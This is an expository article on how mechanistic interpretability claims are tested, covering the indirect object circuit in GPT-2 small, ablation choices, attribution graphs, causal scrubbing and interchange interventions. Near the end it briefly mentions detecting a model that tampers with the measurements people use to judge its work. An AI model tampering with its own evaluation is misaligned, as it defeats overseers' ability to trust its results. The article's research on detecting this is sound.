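A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either would be faithful, and an account of either would be incomplete. GPT-2 small has something like this redundancy: when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Completeness therefore requires that, for every set *K* of the circuit's heads,

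> |F(*C* \ *K*) − F(*M* \ *K*)|

is small, where "\ *K*" means "with *K* removed". It forbids any case in which the same removal cripples the circuit but not the model, or the reverse. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. A search that built up *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues reported this as a failure of their hardest test, and most of the sets made no obvious sense as groups.

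Minimality forbids idle parts. For each head *v*, there must be some set *K* for which

> |F(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − F(*C* \ *K*)|

is large. Every head passed in the sense that it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A completeness claim is easier to refute than a minimality claim because it covers every *K*, and a single bad set refutes it. Minimality requires only one good *K* for each head, and the researchers may search for it. Such a search can easily succeed, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no good *K* exists. None of the three definitions includes a threshold for "small".

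A comparison with a cruder circuit shows how little faithfulness can establish alone. This circuit left out the backup and negative heads, among others, and its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Random and group removals exposed it as less complete. (Causal scrubbing, which researchers have also applied to the indirect object circuit, checks many more swaps.)

The account also led to a prediction about new inputs: if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found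 these prompts without the circuit, so the result supports the algorithm more than the particular heads.

### Tests with a null hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced "small" and "large" with statistical tests. A null hypothesis is the statement a test assumes is true unless the data make it too implausible. In their three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and rejecting it at the 5% level means the circuit fails.

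The equivalence test assumes that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. Its null hypothesis is

> |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1

where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's. The independence test removes the circuit and assumes that the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the scores of the full model. The minimality test examines each edge, or connection, in the circuit. It adds a random path to the circuit, presumes the path useless, and measures how much removing one of its new edges changes the score. The null hypothesis is that removing the real edge has a larger effect than this more than 90% of the time. One edge that clearly falls short is enough to fail the circuit, after a correction for testing many edges.

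They ran the tests on six published circuits. Two of these are in small transformers whose weights a compiler generated from a known program, so the right answer was available.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
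| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing "from 1973 to 19" with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failures are informative, but some are stronger evidence against a circuit than others. The independence test allows no tolerance, so given enough prompts, a circuit will fail if even a trace of information is left over. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. Passes deserve more suspicion than failures, because a circuit passes when the data don't reject the ideal, which will also happen if there are too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a faulty circuit.

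The minimality result is also compatible with the one from 2022. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters when some set of other heads is removed, whereas Shi and colleagues tested whether each connection matters in the circuit as published. About 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

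In two tests that are more lenient, the circuit fails unless the evidence shows that it beats random circuits. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But when the researchers replaced the removed activations with activations from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero, so some of the measured damage came from the method of removal.

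### The ablation is part of the claim

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied this dependence directly. They list six choices behind any ablation of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to change whole parts, connections or complete paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to treat each token position separately
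- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies that they compared had used seven different combinations.

For the indirect object circuit, the original choices gave 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and ablating at every token position lowered it. Scores above 100% mean the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and scores below 0% mean it favours the wrong name. The combination that best matches the original hypothesis, which ablates specific connections at specific positions, gave a median well over 100%.

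The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 1. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 87.5% and 200%, which average 144%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, along with single prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while matching the model on few individual prompts.

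Some of this variation reflects a real difference in what the claim says. In one compiled model, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as unnecessary if the test replaces its activation with one from another input, which changes nothing, but as necessary if the test sets the activation to zero, which destroys the positions. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the right circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined "right" with the same ablation that the methods used. Similarly, in GPT-2, replacing an activation with its average over prompts keeps the information that the next word should be a name, while setting it to zero removes that information. An author who wants to explain how the model chooses between names should use the average,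 and one who also wants to explain why it outputs a name at all should use zero. Either choice is legitimate if the author states it before running the test.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, whereas the indirect object circuit is meant to hold for a whole family of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing the model's layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce those layers' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at once. With the transcoder in place, an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

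To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These steps guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is the same. The graph shows active features as nodes and their contributions to one another as arrows. After software removes the minor nodes, people name the remaining features and group them under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

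Intervening in the original model can show that the graph's arrows are wrong. In the Dallas example, the graph implied that the "Dallas" features drive the "Texas" features but not the "say a capital" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they inhibited the "capital" features instead, activity in the "say a capital" features fell and the "Texas" features hardly changed.

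Other checks could not fail, because the technique holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. For their acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most for each group, so the effect sizes need careful interpretation. Because attention stays fixed throughout, these experiments can't test claims about why the model attended to a particular word.

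The influence shown in the graph and the measured effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72 across many pairs of features. One layer after a disturbance, the substitute's response was close to the model's, but the two diverged over further layers, so a single arrow in the graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

The names and groupings depend on the labeller's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge whether the groups are sensible, and deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams account for. Inhibiting a group has the same effect whatever its name, so a successful inhibition supports the arrow but does not test the name. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the names and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not relabel a group to suit the result. A name is tested only when someone uses it to predict something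 further, as when replacing the "Texas" group with the "California" group produced "Sacramento".

A mechanistic explanation can make predictions that fail. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If that explanation were right, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the 98.

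Labelling can be automated. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026), a language model grouped the features, and on a two-step task about capitals it recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Automated measures rated its groups as interpretable as human ones. Automation makes labelling less work and easier to repeat, but an interpretable group may still be causally wrong. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) notes that automatic labels often go without any causal check, and uses fixed rules to group features by their responses to a small set of chosen prompts. Publishing such rules beforehand gives an author less room to choose a convenient grouping.

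The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. That evidence can support a claim about a single prompt, such as "The model used a Texas step on this prompt." A general claim, such as "The model answers such questions in two steps," would need a stated set of prompts, including the ones where the graph was unreadable.

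### How a claim escapes its test

A circuit can pass an ablation test just by being large. The whole network is perfectly faithful and complete, and a circuit containing most of it will score nearly as well because the test removes almost nothing. Authors should therefore report a circuit's size and everything else the test leaves running. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small covers only 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and token position. But they never ablated the layers of neurons, and the model can't do the task if all of those layers after the first are removed, so their claim is about which heads matter, given the rest of the network.

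A threshold set after seeing the data doesn't test the claim either, because an author who has seen a score of 87% can set the standard for a good circuit at 80%, and a critic can set it at 90%. Leaving the ablation method open causes the same problem, since an author could keep the threshold and change the method until the score passes.

Some conditions don't specify a measurement. For example, "Removing these heads should significantly impair the model" doesn't specify which output to measure, which inputs to use, what to replace the heads' outputs with, or how large the effect must be. If the logit difference falls by 5%, as it did after the name movers were removed, the author can call that either significant or a sign of redundancy.

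### Proposals for stating and checking claims

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos called for falsifiable interpretability research in 2020. According to Lee and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos objected that attention heatmaps and pictures of what a component responds to often build intuition without producing a hypothesis that a result could contradict.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues extended the demand by asking that claims also be reproducible and predictive, and compared families of methods by these standards. They judge that causal methods do better than heatmaps, though hypotheses from causal methods are often only weakly or moderately falsifiable. Steering a model with features from sparse autoencoders is a weak case because the same intervention may work on one input and fail on another, it may alter several behaviours at once, and different features may seem to control the same behaviour.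 Models built to reason through expert-named concepts do better. Experts improved one such model's readings of knee X-rays by correcting its concepts, but such concepts transfer poorly to other tasks. The comparison is an argument based on earlier studies and has no common score.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. For a circuit, one such assumption is that removing a part does not switch on a dormant alternative. None of the papers had a section stating these assumptions, and none fully tested one, though three included a partial check. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind every causal claim, stress-test at least one, and explain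 what changes if the assumptions fail.

The recommendation is sound, but the audit is weaker than its counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. They extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would almost certainly have missed one. Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper also describes the backup heads at length, yet Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways.

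In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann trained a small transformer to check nested brackets and set in advance four numerical thresholds that a description of it had to meet. One limited how far the model's outputs could differ from the description's, and another limited the difference in weights. The other two required correlations above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing or removing single parts.

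Three of the four bars turned out to test nothing within a single model. McCann had derived the description from the trained weights, so the weights matched automatically. The original method for predicting effects did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measured effects apart from rounding, and the correlations rose above 0.999. The paper discloses all this and calls these passes sanity checks. The description failed the one substantive bar, on outputs, with 1.74 times the permitted difference. When McCann applied it to separately trained copies, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, and this failure prompted the paper's main hypothesis, that the copies compute the same function in rotated coordinates. The bars were useful where the description could fail them, but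 the episode also shows that an author has to commit to the prediction method as well as the threshold.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, guidelines that change with experience, and records of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Nobody has yet shown that such a platform would catch errors sooner.

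### The objection that thresholds are arbitrary

A critic can fairly object that any fixed threshold is arbitrary, since no natural boundary separates a correlation of 0.99 from one of 0.98, and that it encourages researchers to choose thresholds they expect to meet. Miller and colleagues' results strengthen the objection, because the same circuit can pass or fail depending on the ablation used.

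Fixing a threshold in advance stops the author from moving it once the result is in, though it doesn't make the chosen number correct. Readers who prefer another threshold can apply their own if the paper also reports the measured value, since "1.74 times the limit" is much more informative than "failed". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* similarly calls for minimal guidelines that inform judgement, and warns against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

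Authors can also base the threshold on a comparison. Shi and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones, though they still had to decide that beating 90% of them was enough. For other methods, a rerun with scrambled labels can serve the same purpose. How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the result. The name movers copied names more than 95% of the time and an average head less than 20%, so any threshold between those figures leads to the same conclusion. The circuit's faithfulness of 87% would pass a threshold of 80% but fail one of 90%, so the author needs a reason for the threshold that a sceptic could have accepted before the experiment.

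## Testing the claim with causal scrubbing

The indirect object circuit's score of 87% measures how well its heads do the task when every other head is held at its average output. It doesn't test the roles that Wang and colleagues gave those heads, because the score would stay the same even if a head used information that nobody described. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a test that also covers the roles. The test makes every activation swap that an explanation implies is harmless, all in a single run, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

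### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis in this method has three parts:

- *G*, a graph of the network's computation. Each node is a computation, such as an attention head, and each arrow carries one node's output to another. Researchers may redraw the graph in any way that leaves its final output the same on every input in the dataset, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms.
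- *I*, a smaller graph that represents the interpretation. Its nodes are things a person can state, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
- *c*, a mapping that assigns each node of *I* to a different node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an arrow, *G* must have the matching arrow.

If a node of *G* has no counterpart in *I*, the hypothesis implies that the node doesn't matter for the behaviour. The behaviour is usually the model's average loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability.

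Redwood Research illustrates the method with a toy network that takes three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three, and node D combines their outputs to return "true" or "false". According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis also treats the third number and node C as irrelevant to the output.

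This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. In one kind, a tester replaces a node's activation with its activation on any input that the interpretation treats as equivalent. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. D's activation can too, because each input has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places. B's activation can't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

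The tester can also replace anything irrelevant with its value on any input. That covers C's output, the second and third numbers as they enter A, and the first and third numbers as they enter B.

### One run of the algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making as many swaps as the hypothesis allows. The example below shows one possible run for the input (5, 6, 7), whose correct label is "true". The other inputs in the example are invented.

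1. D should represent "at least one is above 3". The algorithm draws a random input for which this is also true, say (2, 9, 1).
2. In (2, 9, 1) the first number is not above 3, so A needs an input with the same property, say (1, 7, 5). The second number is above 3, so B needs an input like (0, 4, 8). C can use anything, say (6, 2, 2).
3. A keeps only the 1 from its input and takes the two irrelevant numbers from another random input, so it runs on (1, 3, 9). B keeps only the 4 and runs on (8, 4, 2).
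4. D combines the outputs of A, B and C, and the algorithm compares the verdict with "true", the label of (5, 6, 7).

By now the network has processed none of the original numbers. If the hypothesis is right, the verdict is still correct, because A indicates that the first number is too small and B that the second is large enough. If A also depended on the second number, or if D relied on C, some runs would give the wrong verdict. The tester repeats the procedure for many inputs and averages the loss.

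To put the result on a scale, researchers calculate the loss recovered:

> loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_baseline is the loss after deliberate damage, such as shuffling the model's answers among the questions. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means it does as badly as the baseline. Scores can fall outside this range.

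Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, argues that scoring a whole explanation with a single number requires making every intervention at once, so no simpler method could have done it. However, the algorithm visits each node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### Why the replacements come from other inputs

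Researchers could also test whether a part matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research rejects both methods because of what it takes "doesn't matter" to mean. On the reading it finds more reasonable, later parts of the network may depend on the activation's usual range, but not on which input produced it. Swapping in an activation from a random other input keeps that range and breaks only the link to the right answer. If "doesn't matter" meant that the network never uses the activation, replacing it with an enormous number should have no effect, but doing so would wreck almost any model.

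Setting a part to zero or its average also changes the range, which can make the results misleading. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and an irrelevant part pushes the prediction up when set to its average. Averaging the part makes predictions worse for houses whose prices the model already overestimates, so the part looks important, but it improves predictions for houses whose prices the model underestimates.

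Removing the variation in a part's output can also hide that the part matters. Suppose a network normally relies on part M2 and switches to a backup, M3, only when M2 outputs nothing. Setting M2's output to zero barely changes the network's performance, so M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's output with its activation from another input would leave M3 off and pass the wrong information to later parts, so performance would fall.

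Later experiments support the view that zero is an arbitrary choice, but they also show that resampling involves choices. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests which heads let a model pick up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. When the labels were ordinary words, resampling everything outside the circuit cut the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5 to 0.9 nats more than averaging did. There was no such difference when the labels were arbitrary symbols. Half the replacement prompts had the other label as their answer, so resampling does extra damage only if heads outside the circuit carry evidence about the answer. The larger drop with word labels therefore indicates that the circuit leaves out heads that carry such evidence.

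The choice of replacement prompts also changed some conclusions. When the researchers drew replacements only from prompts with the same set of labels, one result reversed, and the score of a circuit in the Qwen model fell from +0.49 to −0.28. An author who plans to resample therefore has to specify where the replacements will come from.

Replacing activations with averages is not always the less disruptive method, either. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by replacing activations with ones from altered prompts. When the researchers used averages instead, circuits for the docstring task had an accuracy of 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

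### The induction heads

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test the textbook account of induction heads. Suppose a passage has already mentioned Mr. Dursley and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so a good next token is "ley".

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones, and where they match well, it copies more of the value. The textbook account makes a claim about each:

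- The key at "ley" carries the previous token, "urs", which a "previous-token head" in the first layer has copied there.
- The query at the second "urs" carries only the token "urs".
- The value at "ley" carries only the token "ley".

The query for "urs" therefore matches the key at "ley", and the head copies "ley" to the output.

The researchers tested this in a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer had the attention pattern of induction heads, and one in the first layer mostly attended to the previous token. The test passages came from web text and ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The researchers scored the model on the actual next token, whether or not induction would predict it, so a full explanation also had to cover when the heads rely on induction.

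The model's loss on these passages was 0.160. When the researchers gave the two induction heads a different, randomly chosen passage and the rest of the model the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. An account of the heads has to explain this difference of 0.053, so a loss of 0.213 counts as 0% explained and 0.160 as 100%.

The researchers then let the real passage reach the induction heads only along the routes in the textbook account, and sent the other passage along every other route. Restricting only the values recovered 90% of the loss, restricting only the keys 79%, and restricting only the queries 51%. Restricting all three at once recovered 35%, a loss of about 0.194. This was not very surprising, since some of the people who wrote the best-known paper on induction heads guessed the figure roughly right when asked.

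The researchers then revised the account four times.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the typical effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

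Many first-layer heads give some attention to the current token, which changes the token's representation in a regular way. Under the first revision, the induction heads could use these contributions. They still could not use variation in first-layer attention between passages, because the attention patterns came from the other passage.

In the second revision, queries and keys could draw on the three most recent tokens. Under the textbook account, the heads could not match sequences of more than one token, such as "D" followed by "urs".

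For the third, the researchers noticed that three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. They let these heads and the previous-token head process the real passage without restriction when forming the queries and keys. This raised the score to 91%, but the account no longer ruled out anything those four heads might do, and the researchers were unhappy with how little it specified.

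The fourth revision replaced that freedom with a definite claim. A first-layer head receives only the tokens, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current "Democratic". For the queries, the researchers therefore treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and scrubbed whatever was left over. For the keys, they returned to the rules of the second revision. The score fell to 86%.

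The account that scores 86% is better than the one that scores 91%, because it rules out far more and scores only five points lower. An account that ruled out nothing would score 100%, so a reader can't judge a percentage without knowing which swaps the tester made. The researchers also chose each revision after seeing how the last one scored on similar passages, so 86% measures how well the final account fits this model. Predicting the score in another model would be a harder test.

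### Balanced parentheses and the choice of baseline

Redwood Research also tested an explanation of a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones and never closes one that isn't open. The explanation consists of three claims:

1. Two heads check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
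2. The two heads in claim 1 get their information from the start of the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. The third head combines separate checks of the nesting depth at every position.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. Some decline is expected, because each added claim permits more swaps. The full version combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run.

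The score of 72% is lower than a program that explains nothing about the model would get. The original model's loss was 0.0003, the scrubbed model's was 1.22, and the baseline, which came from shuffling the labels, was 4.30. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573, which is a score of 87% on the same scale.

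The researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison, but they defended the result. The scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and they expected that adjusting its confidence alone would make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support them. The scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". But the original model was right almost every time, so measured by accuracy, the explanation closes only about 31% of the gap between a constant guess and the model. The same experiment therefore gives a score of 72% or 31%, depending on the measure and the baseline.

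### Scrubbing the indirect object circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, applied causal scrubbing to their circuit in GPT-2 small. He let the layers of neurons along the circuit's routes work normally and gave every route outside the circuit a prompt with the same template but different names. The model kept 50% of its original logit difference. In a second version, he let information flow freely from the prompt to several of the circuit's groups of heads but kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and the model kept 22% of the original difference.

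The scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 prompts, so the standard errors of the two averages are about 6 points, which is too small for sampling error to explain the gap between these scores and the original 87%.

Variengien suggested two causes. Resampling did more damage than averaging in this case, and scrubbing is stricter about the routes information can take, whereas the original test let a head receive correct information along a route that the explanation did not include. He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of routes for this task, but that many other routes also contribute. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, though not enough for him to seriously question the paper's claims.

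### How a wrong explanation can pass

Redwood Research doesn't guarantee that the test will reject every explanation that is importantly false or incomplete. One problem is that gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. Take a program that should add four numbers but always adds 2 too many, where the last number is either +1 or −1. A false explanation is that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing then replaces that number at random:

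- in half the cases it stays the same, and the error is still 2
- in a quarter it changes from +1 to −1, and the error falls to 0
- in a quarter it changes from −1 to +1, and the error rises to 4

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%. A tester who looked at each input separately would see that half the answers had changed.

Redwood's researchers compared averages because the behaviour they want to explain is often itself an average, such as a model's good performance on a test set. A real network also contains random interference between features, and an explanation that had to reproduce every output would have to account for this noise too. These are fair reasons to use the average as the main score, but a tester can also report the changes on individual inputs, and large changes should prompt a closer look.

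An explanation can also score higher by leaving out parts of the model that hurt its performance on the test inputs. A model may have a rule of thumb that works on some inputs, and other parts that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. If researchers test an explanation on inputs where the rule works, and the explanation omits the suppressing parts, scrubbing those parts improves the score. This improvement can hide the damage from other omissions. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small may be an example of such suppressing parts.

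Scrubbing can reduce noise in a similar way. Suppose two parts of a network each add an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are always identical, their sum has a variance of 4. If the explanation treats both parts as irrelevant and the algorithm draws their activations from different inputs, the errors become independent and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model then looks better because the explanation left out a correlation. Redwood's researchers saw this kind of effect in the parenthesis classifier.

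In an extreme case, the explanation itself supplies the right answers. Suppose a model is asked for a bit it cannot compute. In easy rounds, it gains 2 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds, it would gain 10 or lose 20 by guessing, so it says "I don't know" and scores 0. If both kinds of round are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per round.

Now suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. The algorithm treats a hard round as equivalent to any round with the same supposed output. Half the time it picks an easy round in which the model happened to guess that bit, so the scrubbed model answers hard rounds correctly half the time and its average rises to about 2.6 points. A gain this large should make a tester suspicious, but a smaller one could offset a loss elsewhere without anyone noticing.

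The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, "doctor" and "male" divide the inputs into the same groups and permit the same swaps. Even an imperfect correlation can hide an error. In the parenthesis classifier, an early version of claim 1 left out the check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis but still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but the 88% alone had not revealed the omission.

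Finally, a true explanation may be too general to identify the algorithm. Suppose a program takes two positive numbers and checks whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y*. The explanation that it checks whether *x* is greater than *y* passes perfectly, because the two conditions always agree. Someone who took this as a description of the program's steps would miss the division. Similarly, "this part sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses. Shlegeris replied that an explanation can be more specific. If its graph contains the intermediate steps of one sorting method and the network uses another, the test can reject it.

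### Letting an opponent revise the explanation

Redwood Research proposes catching many of these errors by letting an opponent add detail to an explanation. The tester combines the original with the opponent's version and makes only the swaps that both allow. If the score changes a lot, the original left out something that matters.

In the guessing game, the opponent would add that the model distinguishes easy rounds from hard ones. The algorithm could then no longer replace a hard round with an easy one, and the average would fall from 2.6 points back to 0.25. An opponent could also restore a suppressing head or a correlation between two errors, which would remove the inflated part of the score.

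This procedure doesn't catch the program that adds 2 too many. No matter how the opponent groups the inputs, random swaps within a group turn +1 into −1 as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. A stronger opponent could choose the swaps directly, for example by always replacing the last number with +1. Half the errors would stay at 2 and the other half would rise to 4, so the average would be 3 and the false explanation would fail the test. Neither opponent can separate features that are perfectly correlated in the data, because that takes new inputs.

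The proposal has other gaps. The two sides may divide the network's computation in incompatible ways, and nobody had found a general method for combining such explanations. The researchers also hadn't worked out how to reward an explanation for being specific. Without such a reward, the safest strategy is to permit very few swaps, which leaves the opponent little to attack.

### Doubts about the percentages

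A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its results. He said of scores like 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. A lower score might mean that the explanation was mostly right but lacked some minor factors, or that it was too incomplete to be useful for making an advanced AI system safe.

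He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Researchers would still use the scrubbing score to search for explanations, much as developers train language models to predict text but judge them by how useful their writing is.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin". But he thought the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He thought researchers who study a model's internals should test their techniques on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered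 with the measurements that people use to judge its work.

Shlegeris said few others had built on causal scrubbing because it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field doesn't focus much on checking whether its explanations are faithful. Another participant in the same discussion of Redwood Research's post agreed that low scores had discouraged people, but listed several uses on very small models. This participant had scrubbed published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic and found that the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. An earlier commenter worried that the method sets too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit.

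Practical tasks avoid the problem of interpreting a percentage, because a technique either detects tampering or doesn't. But a technique can succeed without a correct explanation, just as a probe can predict a model's behaviour from activations that don't cause it. That is enough for someone who only wants a working detector, but a developer who argues that a model is safe because of how it computes its answers still needs a faithful explanation.

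### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the interpretation is right, while interchange interventions also include swaps that should change it. In an interchange intervention, the tester patches an activation in the network, makes the corresponding change in the interpretation, and checks whether the two produce the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do.

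*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this idea. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The precise statement about head 6 uses both a swap between countries, which is an interchange test, and a swap between differently worded prompts about the same country, which is the kind used in causal scrubbing.

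Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the interpretation and uses it only to decide which inputs are equivalent. If the toy network that checks for numbers above 3 always answered "false" when it should answer "true", and vice versa, every permitted swap would leave its wrong answers unchanged, so the explanation would recover 100% of the loss. An interchange test would expose the mismatch because it compares the network's answers with the interpretation's.

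When a commenter suggested adding swaps that should change the behaviour, one of Redwood's researchers replied that this might be a good idea but could push the network into states it never normally reaches, where a correct explanation of its normal behaviour might fail. Interchange tests also require a guess about which parts of the network correspond to which variables. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess can miss real structure, while an unrestricted mapping can make the match trivial.

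Scrubbing has an advantage over interchange tests that leave the supposedly irrelevant parts alone. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compares several scores on systems whose true structure is known. In one system, information leaked through a part that the false explanation left out. Scores that also disturbed such parts detected the error as the number of interventions grew, while scores that left them alone consistently missed it. In another system, disturbing these parts sometimes made a valid explanation look worse, which narrowed the gap between valid and invalid explanations.

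### Use in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. It also reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

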